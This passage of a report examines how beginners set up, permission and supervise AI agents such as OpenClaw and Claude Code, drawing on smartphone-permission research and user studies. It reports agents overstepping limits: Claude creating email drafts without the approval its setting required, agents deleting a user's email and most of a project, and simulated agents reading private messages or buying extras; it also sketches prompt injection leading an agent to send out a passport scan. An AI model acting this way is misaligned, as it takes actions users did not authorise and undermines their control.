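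People who follow this advice fully will be fairly safe, but they lose much of the reason to have the agent. An assistant on an empty computer, with an empty email account, can't sort Doreen's inbox or see when she is free to visit her sister. To make OpenClaw useful, people have to ignore part of the advice, and they need some expertise to know which part they can safely ignore.

The steps vary in difficulty. Anyone can leave the gateway on its default setting, if nobody has already changed it. Using a spare laptop costs money but takes little skill. Most people who needed an engineer to install OpenClaw could not set up a virtual machine or use the encrypted connection to the gateway that its developers recommend. OpenClaw also has a command that checks for unsafe settings, which a beginner could run if someone wrote it down.

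Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide for these users. It explains seven risks in plain language and comes with a skill that changes the main security settings automatically, which suits beginners much better than a long checklist. But the guide warns people about malicious add-ons, and the skill is itself an add-on. A criminal could publish a fake security skill under a similar name, and a beginner would struggle to tell the two apart. Building the same checks into OpenClaw's installer would avoid this problem.

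Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, gave the simplest advice. Cruz quotes him as writing that "most non-techies should not install this." A beginner can follow that advice, but free installation events encouraged people to install OpenClaw.

### Did mass campaigns increase exposure?

Most of the well-documented exposure came before the mass campaigns. The count had passed 42,000 on 9 February, almost a month before engineers began installing OpenClaw for the crowd at Tencent. The early surge followed publicity about the software. Cruz found that detected installations rose by 177% from 27 to 28 January, just after worldwide searches for the software's original name peaked.

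Only the March figure could include many people from the Chinese campaigns. Li and colleagues report that web traffic from China to OpenClaw rose more than fifteenfold in a month, and Maor's count doubled in one week of March. This fits the idea that campaigns increased exposure, but publicity, paid installers and businesses could have produced the same rise.

The exposed machines also seem to differ from the laptops of people in the queue at the Tencent event. According to the GitHub critique, SecurityScorecard found 45% of exposed installations on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean, both of which rent out servers. A home router normally blocks unrequested connections from the internet, so a laptop from the event with OpenClaw's default settings is unlikely to show up in a scan. The scans are therefore weak evidence about the retirees in the queue, who were probably more at risk from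 malicious links and skills than from internet exposure.

Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's vice-president of threat intelligence, said that exposure to a flaw usually declines after the first scan as people apply the fix, but OpenClaw's exposure kept rising because new users kept arriving. The company concluded that adoption was outpacing "hardening", meaning work to make installations more secure. But a rising total doesn't show that new users were more likely to be exposed than earlier ones.

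That would require an exposure rate, meaning the share of installations that were exposed. Li and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly users for late April, based partly on websites that compile statistics. Dividing the March count by that number suggests that about one installation in six was exposed. This is only a rough guess, because the March figure is a count of machines and the April figure is a count of people. Showing a trend would also require a similar estimate for January.

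None of the scans in the table recorded who had installed the agent or why. A company running installation events could fairly easily compare its attendees' installations with those of people who had installed OpenClaw themselves in the same week. With people's consent, it could check both groups after a day, a month and six months, recording whether strangers could reach the gateway, whether the software was up to date and which skills the agent had.

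Those two groups would differ in skill from the start, so the company should also randomise part of the event. Half of the people in the queue could get the usual installation, and the other half could get one with locked settings, automatic updates and a ten-minute lesson. If 10% of people with the usual installation and 5% of the others ended up with an unsafe set-up, the study would need about 435 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the queue at Tencent was large enough for that.

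The study should also follow people who arrived too late to get an installation. If most of them never installed OpenClaw, the event created risks that its visitors would otherwise have avoided. If most paid someone else to install it within a week, the event may have changed little, or even made its visitors safer.

### Engineers and managed agents

Having an engineer install OpenClaw probably lowers the risk on the first day, because the engineer can choose a current version, leave the gateway closed and set a proper password. The fix for CVE-2026-25253 was more than a month old by the time of the Tencent event, so a newcomer with a fresh installation could easily have been safer than an enthusiast who had installed OpenClaw in January.

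That advantage fades if the software isn't updated. Suwansathit and colleagues count another 247 advisories between the start of March and mid-April, so a laptop set up on 6 March needed updating soon after its owner took it home. An installer that updates the software automatically would protect people for longer than a careful engineer who helps for twenty minutes. Engineers can also repeat the same mistake on every laptop they set up.

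A managed agent removes more of these problems. Doreen has no gateway to expose, and the company can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. None of the eight agent platforms that Li and colleagues compared both ran on the user's own device and had the strongest level of built-in security. People who can't secure a computer themselves would usually do better with a managed agent.

The company can also misconfigure its own systems, and its customers' skill doesn't protect them when it does. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January, illustrates this risk, though it isn't itself a managed agent. Qi and colleagues report that a badly configured database exposed the keys and private messages of more than 32,000 registered agents, which their owners could not have prevented by securing their own computers.

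Managed agents are also open to prompt injection, and users can still give them too much access. But moving beginners from OpenClaw to a competently run managed agent would prevent most of the set-up mistakes described here without teaching them anything, which counts against premise 4 for this kind of failure.

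## Over-permissioning: from smartphone apps to AI agents

A managed agent spares Doreen most set-up mistakes, but she can still give it far more access than it needs. Smartphone owners face a similar choice each time an app asks for their contacts or location. Researchers have studied how well people choose, and phone makers have changed the options several times, so there is about a decade of evidence on whether people learn to limit what software can access.

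### How much access is too much?

Least privilege, the rule that software should get only the access its task needs, goes back to a 1975 article by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. We therefore have to know an app's or agent's task to judge whether it is over-permissioned.

A torch app turns on a light, so it clearly doesn't need the phone owner's contacts. Researchers can identify unnecessary permissions like this without knowing anything about the owner, by comparing the permissions an app asks for with what its code does. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier analysis of this kind, in which about a third of the apps tested had more permissions than they needed.

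An agent's job is whatever its user asks for next, so the user can't compare its access with a fixed job.

| Errand | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Book a train | Read the calendar, read email, use the card |
| Move a dentist's appointment | Read the calendar, change the calendar, send email |
| Send a passport scan to a travel agent | Open files, send email |
| Find the boiler guarantee | Read email, open files |

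Each errand needs at most three of the six kinds of access, but together the errands need all six. If Doreen allows everything on the first of the month, the agent has more access than it needs during every errand, though about the right amount for the month as a whole. She could instead grant access one errand at a time, but then she would have to work out what each errand needs before the agent starts it.

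She also has to decide how long the access should last. If the agent takes ten minutes to buy one ticket a month, permanent access lets it use the card for about 43,000 minutes a month.

The right limits also vary from person to person, so a developer can't set perfect limits for everyone in advance. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would be too strict for someone who books through a small travel company, and too loose for someone who never wants to share their passport details.

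Extra access is sometimes justified, because limits can make software less useful. Wijesekera and colleagues describe a tool that let people withhold data from apps or supply fake data, and it broke some function in a third of the apps tested. Doreen might reasonably let her agent read all her email so that she doesn't have to find the right message herself. Leaving that access in place after she has stopped using the agent would be much harder to justify.

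### What people noticed when they installed an app

Until 2015, Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app. The owner could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people used this list by surveying 308 Android users online and interviewing 25 more.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People can exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched the interviewees install an app on their own phones. Of the 24 interviewees counted, 4 looked at the permissions, which is again about 17%. Another ten knew the permissions list existed but didn't look at it, and the remaining ten didn't know about it.

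The survey also showed each person three permission warnings and asked what each permission allowed an app to do. Only 3% got all three right, though the scoring was strict: an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea. Bad wording caused some of the mistakes. The warning for permission to make phone calls had the large heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it allowed the app to charge their credit card as thought it allowed calls.

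Felt and colleagues found no link between how long people had owned an Android phone and how well they understood permissions. Younger people did somewhat better on the comprehension test, though no group did well. Three interviewees said they used to look at the permission list but had stopped. One woman had gradually stopped worrying about her location because so many apps asked for it. A few interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that experience can make people less careful.

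Felt and colleagues found that about a fifth of their interviewees both knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. They thought these people could protect others by writing reviews, and six of the 25 interviewees had learned about an app's permissions from a review. Reviews work for a torch app because it does the same thing on everybody's phone. They would work less well for an agent, because whether it needs to read a user's email depends on what that user has asked it to do that week.

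### What apps did with their access

Wijesekera and colleagues wanted to know how often apps used their permissions in ways the phone's owner would have refused. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded every use of a permission and occasionally took a screenshot when an app used one of twelve sensitive permissions. Afterward, the researchers showed people their screenshots, told them what the app had done, and asked whether they would have stopped it.

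The 36 participants said they would have blocked access in 35% of the 423 cases they saw, and 30 of them would have blocked it at least once. In about half of the cases where they wanted to block access, it seemed unrelated to the app's purpose. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

The study shows that people often object to access they have technically agreed to, once they are told about it. But the 35% isn't the share of all access that people would refuse. The researchers deliberately chose a varied set of apps and permissions, and participants lost nothing by refusing because the week was over.

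Users rarely had a chance to object when apps used their permissions, because about 75% of all permission use happened while the app was out of sight, usually with the screen off. Asking the owner every time would not have helped, since apps used the sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour on each phone. Asking only the first time also has a weakness, because someone might let a map app use their location while driving and not expect it to keep tracking them all night.

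### Asking later, and taking access back

Phone makers gradually replaced the list with more flexible choices. Since 2012, Apple's phones have asked for permission when an app needs it, and Android switched to this method in 2015. People could then refuse one permission and still use the app.

For *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 Android users for six weeks and asked them about their decisions as they made them. The users accepted 84% of requests. The 16% they refused matter because Android's old install-time list would have made them accept those permissions or give up the app. Many users decided based on whether the app should need the permission, so the timing of the request seems to have helped them judge it.

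Right after allowing a permission, participants were comfortable with their choice 90% of the time. When asked at the end of the study about some of their apps' access, they were not at all comfortable with 29% of it. The difference doesn't necessarily mean they had changed their minds, since the final survey included apps they had installed before the study. It also described the data in concrete terms, such as an app "knowing who is calling you", so participants may have understood for the first time what they had allowed.

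Similar evidence comes from *A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, which followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. They were more likely to refuse a request they didn't expect and less likely to refuse one that came with an explanation. But explanations can mislead. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that many apps explain a basic permission while asking for more than that. An agent can write a convincing reason for any request, so Doreen shouldn't rely on its explanation.

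Google then made it easier to limit an app's access to location. Android 10 let people share their location only while they were using the app (Chai, 2019, *Giving users more control over their location data*). According to BGR, a technology news site, Google found that more than half of users chose this option. They could already refuse access altogether, so many of them probably wanted to share their location, but less often than the old setting required.

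Android 11 added one-time permissions and automatic expiry, which removes an app's permissions if nobody has used it for a few months. There is little evidence about the effect of one-time permissions, but the evidence on expiry is better. In May 2021, Google reported that expiry had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in 14 days (Android Developers Blog, 2021). In September, it said it would extend the feature to billions more devices from December and switch it on automatically (Android Developers Blog, 2021).

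The 8.5 million figure doesn't measure how much harm the resets prevented, since many of those apps might never have misused their access. But the resets didn't require owners to learn, remember or decide anything, whereas a course probably couldn't have persuaded people to check millions of forgotten apps in two weeks.

### Did users learn, or did phones improve?

Later studies found that people understood permissions only somewhat better, if at all, than Felt and colleagues had reported. Shen and colleagues showed 359 smartphone users the messages that appear when an app asks for a permission, and asked what each one allowed. Only 6.1% got all their questions right. About 37%, for example, thought that an app with permission to use the camera could also look through existing photos. The earlier study's figure was 3%, but the two surveys used different questions and recruited people differently,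 so the increase doesn't show that people had learned.

The new system also created a misunderstanding. Apps written for older versions of Android still got all their permissions at installation, even on newer phones. Shen and colleagues collected settings from 4,636 phones and found at least one such app on 61.8% of them. In their survey, 38.3% of Android users wrongly expected an old app to ask again later. These users were applying the new system's rules to apps that didn't follow them. Agents change much faster than phones did, so their users will probably have this problem more often.

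In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) studied whether people knew what their own apps could do. They monitored the phones of 132 people for two weeks in 2022 and regularly asked them whether a particular app had a particular permission. When the app did have it, people answered correctly 49% of the time, wrongly thought it had no access 21% of the time, and said they didn't know 30% of the time. Each phone had about 280 granted permissions, more than anyone could reasonably remember.

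Of the 132 participants, 125 knew they could revoke a permission, and 92 said they had done so. They made sensible choices, mostly revoking permissions from apps they rarely used or permissions an app didn't need for its main purpose. But the participants were mostly young Europeans, with an average age of 26, who had volunteered for a study about permissions. Even in this group, 11 of the 20 people whose phones had a "Privacy Dashboard", which shows what each app can access, had never heard of it.

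The improvement therefore seems to have come more from changes to phones than from users becoming better at managing permissions. People can often tell whether a request makes sense when they can see what the app is doing, and better-timed requests let them use that judgement. Users did not become good at keeping track of hundreds of permissions, but automatic expiry removed the need to do so.

These findings suggest that agent users won't stop over-permissioning just because they have had some practice. The findings are more encouraging about premise 4, since defaults and expiry can reduce excess access for people who never learn to do it themselves. But the studies measured attention, understanding and settings, not how much money or privacy people lost because of bad permissions or how much of that loss the improvements prevented.

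### Subsidised phones

Programmes that gave people cheap or free phones are the closest smartphone equivalent to a mass onboarding campaign. They could show whether newcomers who arrive through a subsidy come to more harm than people who buy their own phones, but hardly anyone seems to have checked.

The best-known safety problem involved a $35 phone sold through Lifeline, an American government programme that helps people on low incomes pay for phone service. In January 2020 the security company Malwarebytes reported that the phone came with malicious software already installed. One app, which was supposed to update the phone, could install other apps without asking. Another was the phone's own settings app, so the owner couldn't remove it without making the phone unusable. Sprint, which owned the company selling the phone, said it didn't believe the apps were malware.

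If Malwarebytes was right, even an expert who read every permission request would not have been safe, because the software didn't have to ask. The companies that made and sold the phone were responsible for the fault and best placed to find it. A government that subsidises an AI agent should likewise have an independent tester check what the agent can access before its public release. One test could protect every user, including those who never check their settings.

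Researchers studying phone giveaways have mostly examined whether a phone improves people's lives. In Tanzania, Philip Roessler and colleagues randomly gave some low-income women basic phones or smartphones, and mainly measured economic results such as household consumption. In the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, the government began giving smartphones to women in 2018, and researchers studied whether this narrowed the gender gap in phone ownership and use. Neither study focused on malware, fraud or what people's apps could access.

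Without safety results, it is unclear whether the phones were safe. Researchers in a trial like the one in Tanzania could have found out quite cheaply, because they were already interviewing women with and without the phones. They could have asked about money lost to fraud and, with permission, looked at the phones' settings. Evaluators of South Korea's AI for All could avoid the same gap by recording which accounts people connect and whether they ever disconnect them.

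### How people set an agent's permissions

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 designs, published between 2024 and 2026, that let users set their own limits on agents, and compared them with the five commercial agents they had tried. They divide the process into three steps. In the case of Doreen's train ticket, she says that the agent may spend up to £60 on trains this week (specification), the system turns that into a precise rule (derivation), and then something checks each action against the rule (enforcement).

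| Step | The 21 research designs | The five commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Six accept ordinary sentences; others offer fixed choices or structured rules; five ask the user for nothing | Four offer fixed choices; ChatGPT's agent mode offers none |
| Derivation | AI predicts the rule in seven; others translate the user's words or apply the choice exactly | Mostly hidden, because the companies don't publish their code |
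| Enforcement | Twelve use ordinary code that gives the same answer every time | Four ask the user; Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also have an AI decide |

Each step can go wrong. If Doreen has to write the rule in a programming language, she won't write one. If an AI translates her sentence, it may misinterpret it and allow £60 per ticket. If an AI also does the checking, a prompt injection that fools the agent might fool the checker too. A prompt injection can't make ordinary code ignore a £60 limit, but the code needs a rule that defines exactly what counts as a train ticket.

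*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) offers one of the better compromises. A user can type that the agent may see her calendar for July, and an AI turns this into a formal permission that she can check and change before it takes effect. If the agent later needs something else, a screen shows her which permission is missing. But permissions can overlap, so removing one doesn't necessarily end the access. She could revoke the July permission without realising that an older one covers the whole year.

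Another design, MiniScope, applies least privilege by using a mathematical solver to find the smallest set of permissions that covers what a task needs. Doreen would not have to choose the permissions herself, as long as the system interpreted the errand correctly.

Michael and Roesner looked for designs that require little work from the user, state their rules formally and enforce them with predictable code. None of the 21 designs fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents do better on this, although Claude Cowork made changing or withdrawing permissions difficult.

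The commercial products have other weaknesses, as they tend either to ask the user constantly or to let an AI decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, by contrast, freely opened Gmail through the browser. Codex has a setting that lets an AI review actions, which is off by default and, once on, applies to every tool in the session.

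Claude's "Needs approval" setting was the most misleading. Michael and Roesner selected it for creating email drafts, but Claude sometimes created one without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They saw this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic, which makes Claude. An unsent draft does little harm, and Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since. Still, a user who chooses "Needs approval" would expect the agent to ask, and has no reason to look for a stricter setting.

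Nearly all the designs assume that the company running the agent is trustworthy, and only one of the 21 tries to keep the user's data from it. That is a large gap for managed agents. *AI agents can save you money* (Bisaha, 2026) points out that people who want to get the most from an agent have to give up more privacy to technology companies with a mixed record on personal data, and even a perfect £60 limit does not prevent that.

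The review compares designs, so it can't show how much excess access people give their agents. A company could measure this quite easily by recording which permissions each user has granted and which the agent has used in the past month. If most beginners had connected ten services and their agents used two, the company would know that its set-up process requested too much access.

### Logins that the agent never sees

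Some tools let an agent sign in to a website without learning the password. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July on the launch of one of these, 1Password for Claude, made by the password-manager company 1Password. It works as follows, according to 1Password:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for access.
2. 1Password shows the user which login Claude wants. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse.
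3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the password and submits it.
4. If the login fails, 1Password clears the password from the page before Claude looks again.

The approval covers one session, and 1Password deletes its temporary copy of the login within nine hours. It fills in a password only on the website the user saved it for, which also protects against fake login pages. It treats the agent's stated reason for requesting access as untrusted, which is sensible because a prompt injection could have supplied it.

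If an agent knows Doreen's email password, a criminal who hijacks the agent can use the password from anywhere until she changes it. Keeping the password from the agent removes this risk.

However, hiding a password doesn't limit what the agent can do after it has signed in. 1Password acknowledges that its protections don't cover this and that the user then depends on the agent's own safeguards. If Doreen approves a login so that Claude can find her boiler guarantee, Claude may also be able to delete her email during the short time it has access.

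Other credentials instead limit what an agent can do, as a spending cap limits a card. If Doreen connects her calendar through the provider's own sign-in page, the agent usually gets a token that the provider can restrict to reading. Doreen would be safest if the agent's access were limited in both scope and duration.

Few beginners can use 1Password for Claude. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta feature for paying Claude users who have a Mac and a 1Password account. An earlier version, covered in SiliconANGLE's *1Password tackles AI credential risks with new Secure Agentic Autofill integration* (2025), was for developers. In October, Hale's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* (2026) reported the launch of another product, 1Password for Agents. The protection is spreading, but so far it has mainly reached people who already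 care enough about their passwords to pay for a password manager. A mass onboarding campaign could include such a tool from the start, as Kakao plans to include its agent in an app people already have.

### Which smartphone remedies carry over?

Many of the improvements to phones would help with agents, but some need changes first.

| Smartphone remedy | What it would mean for an agent | How well it carries over |
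|---|---|---|
| Asking at the moment of use | A prompt before an unusual access or action | Partly, because the user may be away or see too many prompts |
| Access only while the app is in use | Access only during the current errand | Well, but only with this new meaning |
| One-time permission | A card or login for one purchase | Well |
| Choosing single photos instead of the whole library | Choosing one folder or one month of the calendar | Well, if the other service allows it |
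| Automatic expiry | Disconnecting services the agent hasn't used | Well, if each service expires separately |
| Rules set by the phone's maker | Common rules for every service the agent reaches | Poorly, because no single company controls them all |

Permission requests at the moment of use helped phone owners because they could usually see why an app needed access. But an agent may request permission for step nine of an errand the user assigned an hour ago, while the user is cooking dinner. Automatic rules would reduce these interruptions, though Yan notes that a rule requiring the agent to ask first still leaves each of those decisions to the user.

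Automatic expiry needs the most care to adapt from phones to agents. Android removes permissions from an app that nobody has opened for months. If a company copied this rule exactly, an agent that Doreen used every day would keep all its permissions, including access to the card she connected once in March. The company should instead count the time since the agent last used each connection. This small design change would protect people who have forgotten what they connected.

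The phone maker's control over permissions is harder to reproduce for AI agents. Google can decide that every Android app must ask for location in the same way, and BGR reported that Google would also require developers to get its approval before their apps could collect location in the background. An agent uses email, shopping, banking and railway services run by different companies, and AC4A depends on each company to describe what access it offers and to enforce the limits. If a railway's website offers only a full login, Doreen can't let the agent see timetables and buy cheap tickets without also letting it change her account. KORAIL's official connection for the Korean consortia could allow narrower permissions, whereas an agent that logs in through a browser can generally use whatever the customer's account allows.

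The most important difference is that an agent can move information between services. On a phone, people mostly judge one permission at a time, which usually works for a torch or a map. It is reasonable for Doreen's agent to read email, open files and send email, but with all three permissions, a prompt injection in a stranger's email could make the agent find her passport scan and send it to the stranger. Ten connected services have 90 possible routes from one service to another, which a list of ten permissions doesn't show.

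Some of the research designs deal with this by labelling information instead of services. The system marks the passport scan as private and blocks the agent from sending it anywhere public, whichever tool the agent tries to use. Michael and Roesner found that users of these systems can often label their own request but not the outside data or tools, so somebody else has to label those correctly. Labelling information may still help a beginner like Doreen, who knows that her passport is private but could hardly be expected to trace 90 routes by which it might leave her laptop.

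## Oversight at work: how beginners and experienced users supervise agents

Even an agent with narrow access can do something its user never asked for, so somebody has to notice and refuse. Under Premise 2, beginners lack the skill to do this safely. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, the first heavy users of agents, but one experiment from August 2026 tested people much more like those a mass onboarding campaign reaches.

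### A simulated day with an agent

Yan recruited American adults online and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Each of the 113 people in the final analysis supervised a simulated agent through the same scripted day, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

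Each person used one of three designs:

- *Approving everything* (34 people). The agent asked before each of the 18 actions.
- *Automatic review* (44 people). A language model had checked the actions beforehand. Eight necessary actions ran without a prompt, and the user decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
- *Standing rules* (35 people). Before the day began, people chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

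People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, compared with 53.9% for those with automatic review and about 40% (97 of 245) for those who set their own standing rules. All three groups allowed the great majority of necessary actions, so the first group didn't do better just by refusing more of everything. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between standing rules and approving every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference between standing rules and automatic review did not.

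The 53.9% reflects the users' decisions more than the model's. The model flagged every overreach action, but users allowed 46% of them. If the system had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the agent asked.

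| Overreach action | Approving everything | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
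| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, but a traveller might be glad that the agent confirmed the flight. Excluding that action, people who were asked to approve every step blocked 68% of the overreach. A traveller seems less likely to want an agent to read their private messages to plan a trip, yet at least a third of the people asked in each group allowed it.

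### Why people's own rules did worse

People chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions triggered a prompt. They approved 133 of these. Another 15 actions ran automatically under "do it automatically" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

Broad rules are hard to commit to. Doreen can't tell an agent never to spend money if she wants it to buy her a train ticket, and "never" rules in the experiment blocked 11 necessary actions. For private information, a "never" rule would have stopped all the overreach without blocking anything necessary, because none of the day's tasks required any. But people had to choose a rule before they knew that, and 23 of 35 chose "ask me first".

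This explains why so many decisions came back, but not why people then approved two-thirds of the actions, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Part of the reason may be that the people who objected most to an action had already banned it, so only more relaxed people saw the prompt. It can't be the whole reason, because even if this group had refused every action that a rule settled without asking, it would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. Writing a rule may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

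Approval fatigue doesn't explain the result either, since the people who answered the most prompts blocked the most overreach. The study took about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to build up.

People sometimes approved the kinds of actions they had said, when judging examples before the simulated day, they would never allow. In the standing-rules group, 56 later prompts matched an example to which the person had answered "never", and people approved 24 of them. Some may have reconsidered for good reasons once they saw the details, while others may have clicked approve without much thought.

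People in all three groups reported feeling in control, and none of their five ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the other designs. A company that surveys its users about control would therefore learn little about whether they are stopping overreach.

No real money or messages were at stake, so people may have been more careless than they would be at home. Yan also recruited some people later and assigned them all to standing rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. That probably doesn't explain the result, because in the original random sample the standing-rules group still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve everything. The bigger problem for premise 2 is that the experiment had no expert group, so it shows that people without software backgrounds let a lot of overreach through, but not that experts would have stopped more.

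### What experience changes

One experiment did compare programmers of different skill levels. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks in Python and a coding agent to help with them. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent error, one that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

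Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors. People who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7% (two of twelve attempts), intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the overall link between skill and success was statistically significant.

In this study, people who knew Python caught more errors, whether or not they were used to AI agents. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This casts doubt on the idea that users will learn to supervise an agent simply by using one for a few months.

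People who missed an error usually didn't suspect it. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the code when they missed the error, compared with 10.8 minutes when they caught it.

Seeing their own mistakes may have helped participants fix silent errors. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the increase. The effect of a visible failure also seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught half of the silent errors that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

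Anthropic has much more data on experienced users, from its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users. In the table, a "turn" runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs on full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
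| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, not less. New users approve each step, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were steering the work but not necessarily catching dangerous actions.

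The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its findings on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users might have preferred auto-approve anyway. New users also had to change a setting to turn it on, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

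A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at how about 400,000 Claude Code sessions ended. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise from novice to expert. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user got what they wanted and there was solid evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

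However, this measure could count an unsafe session as a success, such as one where Doreen's agent books the right train but reads her private messages along the way. Giving up may even be the safest thing a confused beginner can do. A typical novice instruction set off about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert, so novices had fewer actions to supervise at a time. The expertise rating also partly depended on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look like a novice.

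Expertise in this study means knowledge of the task, not skill with agents or code. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but counts as an expert on a bookkeeping program because they know exactly which rules it must follow. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs, so a programming career made little difference.

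Both studies suggest that people supervise better when they understand the work. Doreen has been buying train tickets for decades, so if the agent picks a single when she wanted a return, she might notice sooner than a programmer who always drives. But if she asks the agent to sort out inheritance tax, she may be a poor supervisor however long she has used it.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that people stop paying close attention after enough of them. By August, the acceptance rate had reached 97%, according to Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026).

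A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Cursor, another coding tool, has an automatic reviewer that can't get tired. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The two tools check different actions, but a careful human reviewer might also approve well over 90%. To measure fatigue, a researcher would need to know what share of harmful requests people approve, and whether that share grows as they see more prompts.

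For comparison, Vonk also relays that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users seem willing to think about a question about the work as a whole, although many of those rejections were probably requests for a better plan, not refusals of a dangerous one.

Practitioners' own accounts provide more direct evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission prompts: 47.7% believed they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher. One interviewee said that checking requests defeats the point of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

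But about 77% of the same people said they check more carefully when an agent wants to change files, delete something or gain more control of the computer. Checking selectively is a sensible use of limited attention, as long as the prompt shows which requests are dangerous.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one of them, the agent asked to run a project's set-up script. Such a request looks routine, but anyone who approved it also approved whatever code the script contained.

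Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues identified a problem with the user's review in 105 reports. In 80, the user had switched on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (some reports had both problems). Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was not fully recoverable. One person turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

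These reports can't show that auto-approve causes the problems users run into. Auto-approve was a factor in 28% of the reports, but Anthropic's figures suggest that 20% to 40% of Claude Code sessions use it, so its users may not be over-represented. Problems with the user's review contributed to fewer reports than faults in the model (168) or faults in the program around it (218).

The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, described earlier, never showed her an approval prompt, so approval fatigue doesn't explain the deletion. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an instruction dropped out of the agent's context, as her order to wait did, and 38 in which the agent ignored an instruction. Yue's expertise may have helped her end the deletion, since a beginner might have kept typing "stop".

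### Do beginners supervise worse, or does everyone?

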